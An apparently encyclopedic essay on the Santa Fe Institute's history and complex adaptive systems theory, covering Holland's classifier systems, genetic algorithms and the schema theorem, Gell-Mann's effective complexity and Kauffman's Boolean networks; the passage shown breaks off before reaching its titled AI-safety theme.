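# The Santa Fe Institute's theory of complex adaptive systems and its use in AI safety

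## How the Santa Fe Institute began and what it set out to study

A group of scientists, most of them from the nearby Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded the Santa Fe Institute in 1984 as a private, non-profit research centre in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Its researchers popularised the idea of a complex adaptive system, which has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to experience and to one another. The usual examples are economies, ecosystems, immune systems and minds, and the researchers hoped that one body of theory might cover them all. Some writers on AI safety have since borrowed from this work.

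### The founding

The idea for the institute came from George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb. Starting in 1982, he met weekly with senior colleagues at Los Alamos to discuss large problems in science, as German recounts in *Conception to birth*, a history on the institute's website. Cowan thought physicists had wrongly made a virtue of avoiding the "soft" sciences, and that natural scientists would have to make the first move. The group settled on a plan for a graduate school with no departments. David Pines, a physicist at the University of Illinois, joined early in 1983 and soon brought in Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate from Caltech whose prestige greatly helped recruiting.

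They incorporated in May 1984 as the Rio Grande Institute. They would have preferred "Santa Fe Institute", but a local treatment centre for alcoholics held that name until Cowan bought it for $5,000. By German's account the new name became official at the first board meeting, in March 1985. (A timeline that the Santa Fe Institute (1994) printed in its tenth-anniversary Bulletin has November of that year instead.)

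The founders hoped for far more money than they had in the early years. A 1984 vision statement put the necessary endowment at about $250 million, and Gell-Mann wanted $300 million. The institute's entire budget was $83,000 in 1985 and $97,000 in 1986. In late 1986 and early 1987, the US Department of Energy promised $250,000 a year for four years, and the National Science Foundation agreed to match the annual sum. The grants paid for workshops and visitors but were far too little for a graduate school. Pines told German that the founders finally gave up on having one after 1991.

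### Finding a subject

When the founders signed the papers in 1984, they had not agreed on what the institute would study. Pines recalled that everybody had a favourite topic. They decided to pick people first and ask them what was interesting, so they invited some 60 people to Santa Fe for two workshops titled "Emerging Syntheses in Science". The workshops took place on 5–6 October and 10–11 November (Pines, 1988, *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science*).

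Stephen Wolfram, a 25-year-old physicist, was one of the youngest people at the October workshop. He had been experimenting with cellular automata, computer-generated patterns of cells that all change by one simple fixed rule, and had been surprised to find that very simple rules could produce very complicated behaviour. According to Wolfram's *My Part in an Origin Story* (2019), the older men spent the Saturday afternoon planning a great interdisciplinary university until he asked what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars. Cowan asked for a better idea, and Wolfram proposed that they study "Complex Systems Theory".

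Gell-Mann remembered the choice of subject differently. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Research and study at Santa Fe. The founding workshops*, he said that the talks turned out to overlap, since most dealt with simplicity and complexity and a great many dealt with evolution, learning and adaptation. A Los Alamos meeting on evolution, games and learning at about that time covered much of the same ground. Both men were recalling events from long before, and both may be right. The letter inviting Wolfram already contained the phrase "highly complex, interactive systems", so he did not introduce the word. He seems to have contributed the idea that complexity could be a subject in its own right, with general theories. The word "adaptive" must have come from other people, since Wolfram suspected at the time that adaptive systems might be fundamentally different from the ones he studied.

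The institute's first sponsored meeting, in November 1985, was about superstrings, a topic in particle physics that Pines later judged too narrow. In the summer of 1986, Marc Feldman and Jack Cowan (a different Cowan from the president) ran a two-week workshop on complex adaptive systems that was meant to define the institute's approach. German credits the events of that period with drawing in John Holland, a computer scientist from the University of Michigan, and the biologist Stuart Kauffman. The institute also co-sponsored a 1986 workshop on adaptive neural networks and convened small groups on candidate topics, including artificial intelligence, cognition and theoretical immunology. The leaders hoped these groups would grow into formal research networks, but none did.

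Economics was the subject that attracted substantial funding. John Reed, the chief executive of the bank Citicorp, wanted to know why the bank's economists had not foreseen its losses in Latin America. After a day of discussion in August 1986, Reed agreed to fund a workshop, and in September 1987 ten economists and ten natural scientists spent about ten days explaining their fields to each other. *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics* (Fontana, 2009) describes a fairly difficult encounter. The physicist Philip Anderson, one of the two chairmen, is said to have asked the economists, "And you guys really believe that?" Kenneth Arrow, the other chairman, wanted to add to standard economics where it failed, not replace it. W. Brian Arthur of Stanford was the only economist present from outside the mainstream.

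Reed then committed $1 million over four years. The money paid for a research programme that began in 1988 with Arthur at its head. In *Complexity Economics*, Arthur, Beinhocker and Stanger call it the institute's first. Fontana finds that talk of complex systems and their likeness to economies had been vague until the 1987 meeting, when the institute was more than three years old. Holland gave the programme a more specific account to work with, describing an economy as many dispersed units that act in parallel with few global controls, in which new niches keep opening and which never settles at an optimum.

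The institute was not the only centre in the field. Wolfram opened a Center for Complex Systems Research at Illinois in 1986, and *Computing complex systems* (Li Vigni, 2025) lists another that Grégoire Nicolis established in Brussels in 1991.

### What the words mean

Holland liked to begin with the example of New York's food supply, which can illustrate all the terms. In a public lecture reported in the Santa Fe Institute's anniversary Bulletin, he pointed out that the city holds about a week's food at any time. Nobody plans the supply as a whole, yet people expect to find what they want in the shops and generally do.

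In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) roughly defined a *complex system* as one made up of a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". Even someone who knew all the parts and the laws by which they interact would have trouble predicting what the whole will do. An *agent* is a part that senses its surroundings, acts, and can change its own rules of action. In a city such as New York, the agents include shoppers, grocers and wholesalers. Holland wrote agents' rules in the form "if such-and-such happens, do this".

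*Adaptation* is a change in those rules in response to experience. A grocer who orders more milk whenever the shelf is half empty is only following a rule, as a simple machine could. The grocer adapts when, after a bad week, he decides to reorder when the shelf is two-thirds full instead. Holland put the time adaptation takes at seconds to hours for a brain, hours to days for an immune system, and months to years for a firm.

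*Nonlinearity* means that effects do not simply add up. In a linear system, the response to two causes together equals the sum of the responses to each, or f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose a shop bakes 100 loaves a day and sells 90. If ten more customers each want a loaf, they all get one, but if another ten come after them, those ten go home with none. Because of effects like this, Holland warned against predicting nonlinear systems from averages and trends.

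If the disappointed customers warn their neighbours, who then buy two loaves the next morning just in case, the shortage makes itself worse. This is a *feedback loop*, a chain of effects that comes back to strengthen or weaken its original cause. Weakening loops are at least as common in a market. For example, the baker notices the queue and bakes 120 loaves, which ends the shortage. The concept is much older than the institute. In 1962, Simon credited it to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and cited Norbert Wiener's 1948 book.

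Finally, *emergence* is regular behaviour in a whole that none of its parts shows alone. New York's steady food supply is emergent because no single grocer feeds the whole city.

### What "adaptive" adds

The weather meets nearly all of these conditions. The atmosphere has a vast number of interacting parts, is nonlinear, and has feedback loops. For example, warm seawater feeds a hurricane, whose winds make more of the water evaporate. The hurricane is also an example of emergence. But the atmosphere follows fixed physical laws and has no rules that it could revise after a storm.

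Jack Cowan and Feldman wrote the institute's first published definition of complex adaptive systems for the 1986 workshop, and Fontana reprints it. It begins with elements whose properties are "modifiable as a result of environmental interaction", which is also true of air, since air warms and cools. The next clause distinguishes adaptive systems from air by adding that they process information and can change their internal organization in response to it.

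Forecasting a complex adaptive system can change what it does. A forecast of a bread shortage sends people to the shops, whereas a hurricane takes the same course whether or not anyone forecasts it. Past success is also a poorer guide in these systems because their members keep learning, which weather does not. Arthur, Holland and two colleagues simulated a stock market with about a hundred artificial traders that started out knowing nothing and learned by spotting patterns in the prices. In one experiment they removed the three most successful traders, let the market run for a day or two, and put them back. According to the Bulletin, the three generally did poorly because the other traders had gone on learning and the old strategies no longer won. This was a small demonstration in an artificial market, and the Bulletin's report gives no figures.

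### Older sources

Much of the rest of the theory was in print before Cowan's first meeting, and two papers matter most. The more famous is *More Is Different* (1972) by Philip Anderson, who later questioned the economists. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that this means anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world.

Anderson's simplest illustration was a series of molecules. Ammonia is shaped like a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The laws of physics are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image, and the molecule turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed a measurable rate for phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and for a sugar molecule of 40 atoms the possibility can be ignored. The laws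 remain symmetrical, but a large enough object gets stuck in one of the two forms. Anderson called this broken symmetry. His grander example was superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, which took physicists 30 years to explain even though they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

Anderson acknowledged that there might be no useful parallel between complexity in physics and complexity in biology or culture. Nearly twenty years later, in *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) welcomed the new science of complexity but worried that it could end up like General Systems Theory, an earlier attempt to find principles common to all kinds of systems. He thought that attempt had been premature and intellectually lightweight.

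Simon had opened his own paper with much the same doubt, that such different systems could hardly be expected to share any nontrivial properties. He then proposed that they might share hierarchy, meaning that their parts are made from smaller parts. Levin's *The Architect of Complexity* introduces the paper for the institute's anthology of foundational works. Simon makes his argument through a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and finally makes the watch from ten of the larger units, for a total of 111 assemblies.

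If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus completes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora completes any one unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. (Counting all the parts each man can expect to handle, about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, gives a ratio nearer 2,000.) Simon did not want anyone to take the number seriously for biology, where the assumptions are unrealistic. He argued that complicated things can evolve in a reasonable time if there are stable intermediate stages, and that we should therefore expect to find a lot of hierarchy in nature.

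The people who gathered at Santa Fe did not agree on where the order in a complex system comes from. Gell-Mann wrote in *Complex Adaptive Systems* that the institute's various groups had somewhat different points of view and had adopted different vocabularies. Holland looked for the source of order in agents that keep recombining rules that have worked before. Gell-Mann emphasized compressed descriptions of past experience and the competition among them. Kauffman thought that much of the order arises before natural selection acts, and Arthur pointed to small accidents that feedback makes permanent.

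## John Holland's account: order built by adapting agents

John Holland had been working on a general theory of adaptation since the 1960s when a 1986 workshop helped draw him to Santa Fe. His fullest statement of the theory is *Hidden Order* (1995), which grew out of lectures he gave at the institute. For Holland, order comes from the agents themselves. Each agent carries many competing rules, and pieces of the successful ones go into new rules. The process has no end point. In *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on his work, his collaborators Forrest and Mitchell recall that Holland regarded a system in stable equilibrium as essentially dead.

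### An agent made of rules

Holland's *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) describes a simple version of such an agent, which he called a classifier system. Its rules all have the form "if this signal is present, send that one". A signal is a string of 1s and 0s. Some signals come from detectors, which register the surroundings, and some set off effectors, which act on them. The rest pass between rules inside the agent. The "if" part of a rule, its condition, may also contain #, which matches either digit. For example, the signal 10011 satisfies the conditions 1#### and 10#11 but not 0#### or 10111.

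Many rules can fire at once, so the agent can handle new situations by combining old rules, without a separate rule for each. The agent also has reservoirs that slowly drain, which represent needs such as food or shelter, and it succeeds if it keeps them full.

When a reservoir fills, it is hard to tell which rules helped fill it. Holland compared the problem to chess, where a player learns at the end that she has won but not which early moves set up the win. His solution, the *bucket brigade*, treats the agent as a marketplace in which each rule's strength serves as its cash. Rules whose conditions are met bid part of their strength for the right to send their signals. The highest bidders pay their bids to the rules whose signals they responded to. A rule grows stronger only if later rules pay it more than it paid out, or if it triggers an action that fills a reservoir.

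Suppose an artificial grocer has three rules that fire in turn. Rule A responds to a forecast of hot weather, rule B responds to A's signal by planning a bigger milk order, and rule C responds to B's signal by placing the order, which earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength, which it gives to the rule whose signal it answered. A's bid goes to no rule, since the forecast came from outside. After the first hot day, C has 100 − 10 + 50 = 140, while A and B each give 10 and receive 10, so they stay at 100. On the second hot day, C bids 14, so B ends with 104. On the third, B bids 10.4, so A ends with 100.4. Credit moves back one rule at a time, and the agent needs no record of the whole chain. Forrest and Mitchell see the method as a forerunner of temporal-difference learning, a family of techniques in modern reinforcement learning.

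The bucket brigade can only rank rules that the agent already has. Holland bred new rules from strong ones using a *genetic algorithm*, the invention for which he is best known. He thought that making rules at random would be as hopeless as inserting random instructions into a computer program. The genetic algorithm cuts two strong rules at the same point and swaps the pieces, a step called crossover. For example, cutting 11#0# and 0#011 after the second symbol gives 11011 and 0##0#. The offspring replace weak rules. Well-tested rules outbid new ones in familiar situations, so the agent mostly tries new rules where it has nothing better.

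### The seven basics

*Hidden Order* lists seven features that Holland thought all complex adaptive systems share. As Smith and Bedau (2000) explain in *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, four of them are properties. *Aggregation* is the joining of simple agents into larger ones, as cells make up a body. *Nonlinearity* means that a combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, as with the bakery that runs out of bread. *Flows* of resources pass through the system, which often keeps its identity while its parts are replaced. The last is *diversity*. Holland did not expect these systems to settle into a few well-adapted types, and he called perpetual novelty their hallmark.

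Most of Holland's explanation relies on the other three, which are mechanisms. A *tag* is a visible mark that agents use to choose whom to interact with. The green cross outside a pharmacy is a tag, because it lets people who need medicine find the right shop without checking what every shop in the street sells. Tags let agents sort one another into kinds, so groups with boundaries can form. Holland also used tags inside a single agent, where several rules that respond to the same tag work together as a module. He compared these tags to the headers on internet messages. The genetic algorithm can change a tag like any other part of a rule, so new modules can arise as the agent adapts.

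An *internal model* is a structure an agent uses to anticipate what will happen next. Some models are tacit. A bacterium that swims towards a rising concentration of a chemical behaves as if food lay ahead because evolution has built that prediction into its behaviour, though the bacterium does not represent the future. An agent can use an overt model to explore alternatives before acting, as a chess player does when she looks several moves ahead. According to a summary of Holland's 1992 essay *Complex Adaptive Systems*, he considered internal models the fundamental attribute of these systems. Anticipation can affect a system even when it is mistaken, as when traders expect an oil shortage and prices rise though the shortage never comes.

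*Induction*, an earlier book that Holland co-wrote, also gives a test for whether a model is valid. A model groups many states of the world into a few classes, such as "moving object" and "stationary object", and has rules for which class follows which. It is valid if the next state of the world belongs to the class it predicts. With experience, the agent can divide "moving object" into narrower classes such as "insect", while keeping the general rule for cases that the narrower classes do not cover.

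A *building block* is a reusable part that agents can combine with others in many ways. In chess, for example, forks and pins recur in games that are otherwise new. Holland's favourite biological example was the Krebs cycle, a loop of eight proteins found in all aerobic organisms from bacteria to elephants. The idea resembles Simon's stable sub-assemblies, but Holland was more interested in how a system finds its building blocks. In his primer *Complex Adaptive Systems*, he proposed that candidate blocks compete at every level of the hierarchy and that the winners become the material for the next level up. Competitions at higher levels take longer, so ecologies change more slowly than proteins.

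Smith and Bedau doubt that the seven features are equally fundamental, and question whether all of them are necessary and whether they are independent of one another. They suspect that a single property, the open-ended emergence of hierarchies of adaptive structures, explains the rest.

### Echo

Holland designed a computer model called Echo after Gell-Mann asked him for one in which natural selection creates complex structures. *The Ecology of Echo*, by Hraber, Jones and Forrest, describes a version in which the world is a grid of sites that produce a few kinds of resource, each represented by a letter. An agent's genome is made of these letters, and the agent can reproduce only when it has stored enough of them to copy its genome. Holland therefore needed no outside score of fitness, since an agent's success depends on its surroundings and the other agents it meets.

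When two agents meet, the program compares each agent's tags with the other's conditions to test for combat, then trade, then mating. The winner of a fight takes all the loser's resources, traders hand over their surplus of one resource, and mates swap parts of their genomes. Agents can see each other's tags but not each other's conditions, so an agent can bluff, for example by looking dangerous when it is unwilling to fight.

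Holland's example was a small ecology in which flies are parasites on caterpillars, ants attack the flies, and the caterpillars reward the ants with honeydew. A few letters are enough to encode these relationships. In the version that Smith and Bedau print, the fly's combat condition matches the caterpillar's tag, and the ant's combat condition matches the fly's tag. The ant and caterpillar have matching trade conditions, and the caterpillar trades the letter b, which appears many times in the ant's genome.

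That shows Echo can represent such an ecology, but Holland hoped one would evolve. Hraber and colleagues compared Echo with a neutral version in which selection was random. They found that evolution made a real difference, and that Echo roughly reproduced the relative abundance of species seen in nature and the way the number of species grows with area. Forrest and Mitchell add that agents sometimes discovered mimicry and used it to deceive competitors.

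Smith and Bedau were less impressed. They ran a later, simplified version of Echo thousands of times, and nothing like the caterpillar ecology ever appeared. In every run that they analysed closely, agents that all traded the same single resource came to dominate. Successive genomes contained more and more of that resource. The extra letters gave the agents no new abilities, but meant that they needed more resources to copy themselves. Agents that copied themselves less often kept more in reserve and lived longer, because Echo kills agents whose reserves run too low. Populations whose genomes contained four units of the traded resource had about 45 to 50 agents, and those with nine units had about 95. At higher mutation rates, fighters occasionally wiped out the traders and then died out themselves, after which new traders took over.

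Smith and Bedau concluded that Echo is not a complex adaptive system by Holland's own standard, and that no other model they knew of was one either. Tags and building blocks were present only because the designers had put them there. Smith and Bedau admit that their results conflict somewhat with the earlier ones, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks, since a population can have a realistic mix of common and rare genomes even if the genomes all behave alike. Their test of Holland's theory is the more demanding one. In 2006 Holland wrote that no computer model yet showed open-ended evolution.

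### The schema theorem

The best-known mathematics in Holland's account concerns the genetic algorithm and dates from his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. In its basic form, the algorithm keeps a population of bit strings, copies the fitter ones more often, and then applies crossover and occasional random mutation. A *schema*, in Holland's sense, is a pattern that fixes some positions and leaves the others open. Gell-Mann used the word differently. With # again marking an open position, 111####### is the schema of all ten-bit strings that begin with three 1s.

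Every ten-digit string belongs to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, schemas, since each position can be fixed at its actual value or left open. Testing one string gives a little information about all of these schemas, an effect Holland called implicit parallelism. He compared choosing among schemas to playing a slot machine with two arms of unknown payoff. A gambler should favour the arm that looks better but keep trying the other in case the early results were misleading. Holland argued that the number of pulls on the better-looking arm should grow slightly faster than exponentially with the number on the worse one.

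To see how a genetic algorithm shifts its trials, suppose that m strings in the population carry a schema H. Their average fitness is f(H), and the average for the whole population is f̄. If strings reproduce in proportion to fitness, selection alone would give m × f(H)/f̄ copies in the next generation, but crossover and mutation may break some of them. Let l be the length of the strings and δ the distance between the first and last fixed positions of the schema. A single cut can fall in any of l − 1 places, of which δ lie inside the schema. If crossover happens with probability p_c, the chance that it breaks the schema is at most p_c·δ/(l − 1). The schema has o fixed positions, its *order*, and each digit mutates with probability p_m, so mutation damages it with a chance of at most o·p_m. The theorem follows:

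expected copies next generation ≥ m × (f(H)/f̄) × [1 − p_c·δ/(l − 1) − o·p_m]

With m = 10, f(H)/f̄ = 1.3, l = 10, o = 3, p_c = 0.7 and p_m = 0.01, the compact schema 111####### has a δ of 2, and its expected number of copies is at least 13 × (1 − 0.156 − 0.03), or about 10.6. The schema 1###1###1# also has three fixed positions, but they are spread out, so δ is 8 and the bound is only about 4.5. Strings that carry either schema are 30 per cent fitter than average, but the theorem guarantees growth only for the compact one. This is why Holland expected good building blocks to be short.

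The figure of 4.5 is a lower bound, because a cut inside the schema does no harm if the other parent has the same digits there, and crossover can also create new copies. One generation's figure can't simply be multiplied over many generations, because as fit strings spread, the population's average fitness rises towards theirs and the advantage of 1.3 shrinks.

The theorem also doesn't explain how the algorithm discovers better schemas. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, point out that it accounts only for the way crossover disrupts schemas. The claim that crossover joins good short schemas into better long ones is a separate conjecture, the *building-block hypothesis*. Many people cited the theorem to explain the algorithm's power, but Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, lists several researchers who had already disputed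 this explanation.

### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed the Royal Road functions specifically to be solved by combining building blocks. The simplest, R1, uses strings of 64 digits divided into eight blocks of eight. A string scores 8 points for each block that is all 1s and nothing for an incomplete block, so the best possible score is 64. The researchers expected the genetic algorithm to find complete blocks on different strings and quickly combine them. They expected hill climbers, which alter one string a digit at a time, to do badly.

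Two of the three hill climbers did fail to find the best string within 256,000 evaluations. They accepted only changes that raised the score. The third flipped a random digit and kept the change unless the score fell, so it could move across the wide plateaus of equal scores between one completed block and the next. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* that it needed 6,179 evaluations on average, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334.

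Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the genetic algorithm's slowness to *hitchhiking*. When a string completes a block, its descendants spread quickly through the population and carry copies of the rest of the string, including any 0s in the other blocks. They displace strings that had made progress on other blocks, so crossover has fewer useful pieces to combine. Blocks close to the completed one are affected most because crossover is less likely to separate them from it.

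To see how fast the algorithm could be without this problem, the researchers analysed an idealised version that draws a fresh random string each time and instantly saves any new block it finds. For N blocks of K digits, its expected time is about 2ᴷ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or roughly 700 evaluations for R1. The hill climber takes about N times as long, because most of its flips fall in blocks that are already complete or change only one block at a time. The researchers' formula for the hill climber gives 6,549 evaluations, close to the observed average. Nobody could use the idealised version in practice, because it has to be given the right blocks in advance.

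A real genetic algorithm can approach this speed only under certain conditions. The population must be large enough, and mutation frequent enough, that no position gets stuck at one value in almost every string. Selection must be strong enough to keep good blocks but slow enough to limit hitchhiking. Crossover must combine blocks quickly compared with the time it takes to find them, and the string must contain enough blocks for the factor of N to matter. Some of these conditions conflict. For example, a high mutation rate keeps the population varied but also destroys completed blocks.

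The researchers then tried a harder function, R4, which had sixteen blocks and gave only small rewards for each higher level of combination. This time the genetic algorithm assembled groups of two and four neighbouring blocks much faster than the hill climber, and it reached groups of four about twice as often. Neither assembled a group of eight within a million evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues called these results preliminary.

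The experiments show that a much simpler method can suit a problem made of building blocks, though they do not refute the building-block hypothesis. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the hypothesis is not enough to explain when a genetic algorithm will do well. Holland seems to have accepted that the theory was unfinished. According to Malina's review of *Hidden Order*, he calls in the closing chapter for a mathematics of competition and recombination, which computer experiments cannot supply on their own. In their retrospective, Forrest and Mitchell write that it is still controversial how far Holland's principles govern adaptive systems.

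### Emergence from rules

In his next book, *Emergence* (1998), Holland examined how simple rules produce regularities that nobody wrote into them. Chess, one of his standard examples, has fewer than two dozen rules, yet players are still finding new patterns in it after centuries of study.

Holland proposed a common form for models of this kind, the *constrained generating procedure*. It consists of connected mechanisms, each with an internal state, inputs, and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and inputs. A modeller connects mechanisms by making the state of one an input to another. Running the model generates sequences of states, and the connections constrain which sequences can occur. In a more flexible form, the connections can change as the model runs. Holland showed in detail how to recast simple neural networks and cellular automata as constrained generating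 procedures.

He did the same for a checkers program that his friend Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s. Samuel chose some features of the board, such as being a piece ahead. The program weighted these features to forecast how well a position would turn out, and changed the weights when the forecasts were wrong. It learned to play well enough to beat Samuel. The skill was emergent in Holland's sense because no single part of the program could play well. But in a review of *Emergence*, Curzon Price points out that Samuel supplied the features ready-made. To suggest how a machine might form its own categories, Holland described a network of artificial neurons that learns to recognise triangles.

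Holland proves that any constrained generating procedure can serve as a single mechanism in a larger one. He would have liked to call such a composite an emergent object and to treat the move from parts to composites as a move up a level. In *Game Rules, or, Emergence according to Holland*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that any combination of mechanisms makes a composite, however ugly its behaviour. In a model of New York's food supply, three grocers and half a bakery would form one. Emergent things are supposed to be simpler to describe than their parts, and Holland gives no way to identify the composites for which that is true. Shalizi sees this missing definition as a central gap in the book, but he credits Holland with being frank about it and thinks the book at least brought the problem closer to something scientists could solve.

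Curzon Price suggests persistence as the missing criterion. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, a small pattern called a glider keeps its form as it moves across the grid, so anyone who has noticed it can predict where it will go without working out every cell. Persistence also fits another of Holland's examples, the standing wave in front of a rock in a stream. The criterion does not specify how long a pattern must last, or under what disturbances.

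In 2006 Holland wrote that research on complex systems could probably advance quickly without a precise definition of "emergence", just as biology had without sharp definitions of "life" and "species". But biologists agree about nearly all cases of life, and it is much less clear that people would agree on which patterns in an economy or a mind are emergent.

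## Gell-Mann, Kauffman and Arthur: three other sources of order

Holland never said how to tell an emergent pattern from an arbitrary collection of parts. Murray Gell-Mann worked on the related problem of measuring how much pattern a thing has and finding out where the pattern came from.

### Gell-Mann: compressed experience and frozen accidents

In *The Quark and the Jaguar* (1994), Gell-Mann describes an adaptive system as one that finds regularities in the data it takes in and compresses them into a short description, called a *schema*. The system combines the schema with new data to predict what will happen or decide what to do, and the results affect which schemata survive. For example, a grocer might compress years of receipts into the schema "milk sells well on hot Saturdays", while his partner believes that paydays matter more. Milk sales on a cold payday would help show who is right.

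In a 1997 interview with Web of Stories, Gell-Mann gave a genotype, a scientific theory and an idea as examples of schemata, and said that Holland would call them internal models. In Gell-Mann's account, old schemata mutate or give way to others, but he was less specific than Holland about how new ones arise. His more distinctive contribution was a measure of what a schema captures, *effective complexity*, which Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2003) define as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities.

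An older measure, algorithmic information content, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a complete description of the thing and then stops. The program for a string of a million 1s is tiny because it needs only the digit and the number of repetitions, and that number takes about 20 binary digits to write. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the full list. By this measure coin tosses are as complex as anything can be, which is why Müller, Szkoła and Ay (2024) deny in *Effective Complexity* that it measures complexity at all.

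Gell-Mann and Lloyd solved this problem by splitting the description in two. One part describes a set of strings that share the same regularities, and the other picks out the actual string from that set. Only the first part counts towards effective complexity.

| A million binary digits | Description of the regularities | Digits needed to pick out the string |
|---|---|---|
| All 1s | Very short: "a million 1s" | None |
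| Coin tosses | Very short: "any million digits" | About a million |
| A novel in digital form | Long: spelling, grammar, characters, plot | Many, but well under a million |

The definition needs a rule against describing the novel as "any million digits" too and treating the rest as chance. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) gives a formal version, in which a theory is a description of a set of strings. The string must be typical of the theory, and the theory plus the information needed to pick the string out of the set must be at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the string. Effective complexity is the length of the shortest theory that meets both conditions. Describing the novel as "any million digits" fails the second condition because the total is too long.

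*Measuring complexity* (2019) points out that Gell-Mann and Lloyd acknowledged that the observer decides what counts as a regularity. Gell-Mann's example, from the Web of Stories interview, was the second million binary digits of pi. They look random, so an observer would give them a low effective complexity. Once the observer learns what they are, their effective complexity is still low, but for a different reason: a short program can print them all. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so effective complexity is harder to measure than to define.

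Gell-Mann then traced regularities to only two sources in his essay *Plectics* (1996). One is the fundamental laws of physics, which he expected to be very simple. The other is *frozen accidents*, chance events that could have turned out differently and have many lasting consequences. For example, Henry VIII became king of England because his older brother died, so a historian who finds Henry's name on one coin can expect to find it on other coins, in charters and in court records. The right-handedness of some important molecules in all known life may be another frozen accident. If no physical law favours that form, life's common ancestor may have had it by chance.

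Most accidents make almost no difference to the future. Gell-Mann's account explains why a biologist or historian needs more than the laws of physics, but not why a few accidents freeze.

### Kauffman: order before selection

The biologist Stuart Kauffman thought that his colleagues gave natural selection credit for order that would have existed without it. He called such order "order for free", and *The Origins of Order* (1993) is his fullest case for it. Much of the case rests on *random Boolean networks*, simple models of how genes switch one another on and off. A network has N genes, and each receives signals from K others chosen at random. Each gene has a random rule that determines its next state for every combination of signals. All the genes update together. Since the number of possible states is finite and the rules are fixed, the network must eventually return to an earlier state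 and then repeat the same cycle of states.

One of Kauffman's small examples has three genes, each of which receives signals from the other two. Gene 1 turns on only if both of the others are on, while genes 2 and 3 turn on if at least one of the others is. There are eight possible states. If all the genes are off, they stay off. If only gene 2 is on, the next state has only gene 3 on, and the network alternates between these two states forever. From any of the other five states, the network ends up with all three genes on, and they stay on. The network therefore always settles into one of three patterns, without any selection.

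The effect is much more striking in large networks. With 100,000 genes there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, but Kauffman's simulations suggested that a typical cycle at K = 2 would have only about √100,000, or 316, of them. If every gene instead receives signals from all the others, a network of just 200 genes has cycles of around 2¹⁰⁰ states.

The value K = 2 is special because of how disturbances spread. Each gene sends signals to K others on average. If the rules are random, flipping one gene gives each of those a one-in-two chance of changing, so one change causes K/2 further changes on average. Disturbances die out at K = 1, grow by half at each step at K = 3, and stay about the same size on average at K = 2.

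Kauffman then suggested that each cycle corresponds to a type of cell. His simulations gave about √N different cycles, which for 100,000 genes was close to the roughly 250 human cell types then recognised. This match has not held up. In 2003 Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved that the number of cycles at K = 2 grows faster than any power of N, so the simulations must have missed most of them. Humans also turned out to have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The more general finding, that sparsely connected random networks can be very orderly, does not depend on the match with cell types.

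Kauffman's other main argument is about what selection can achieve. It uses a *fitness landscape*, which represents every possible design as a place and its success as the height there. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) credits Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger with a late-1980s model in which the ruggedness of the landscape can be adjusted. Each of N genes contributes a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own state and the states of K other genes. The fitness of the whole is the average of these contributions.

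With K = 0, each gene has a better setting regardless of the others. Evolution can improve the genes one at a time, and every uphill path leads to the only peak. At the other extreme, K = N − 1, changing any gene changes every contribution, so neighbouring designs have unrelated fitnesses. If N = 10, a design has ten neighbours that differ from it by one gene. It is a local peak if it is the fittest of the eleven, which has a probability of 1/11. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs, so the expected number of peaks is 1,024/11, or about 93. The general formula, 2ᴺ/(N + 1), gives almost 50,000 for N = 20.

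Having many peaks matters more because most of them are not high. At K = N − 1, each uphill step roughly halves the number of better designs within reach, so climbs are short. As N grows, the peaks they reach get closer to the landscape's average height. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Kauffman calls this the "complexity catastrophe", and a small K avoids it.

Kauffman concluded that selection works well only on organisms whose parts do not interact too much, and that self-organization helps to produce such organisms. The model supports the first claim better than the second. Its fitness values are random numbers, so it cannot show how much real genes interact, or whether earlier selection reduced that interaction.

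### The edge of chaos

Kauffman thought that living systems lie near the *edge of chaos*, the boundary between frozen and disordered behaviour. The computer scientist Christopher Langton expected complex computation near the same boundary, because computation requires both storing information and moving it around. A frozen system can store information but not move it far, and a chaotic one soon scrambles it.

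Langton worked with cellular automata, the grids of cells that had fascinated Wolfram. He described each rule by a number, λ. When cells have two states, 0 and 1, λ is the fraction of entries in the rule's table that are 1. If λ is close to 0 or 1, nearly every cell soon has the same state. The average rule with λ near 0.5 is chaotic. For the automata in the experiment below, the transitions between order and chaos were at λ values of about 0.25 and 0.80.

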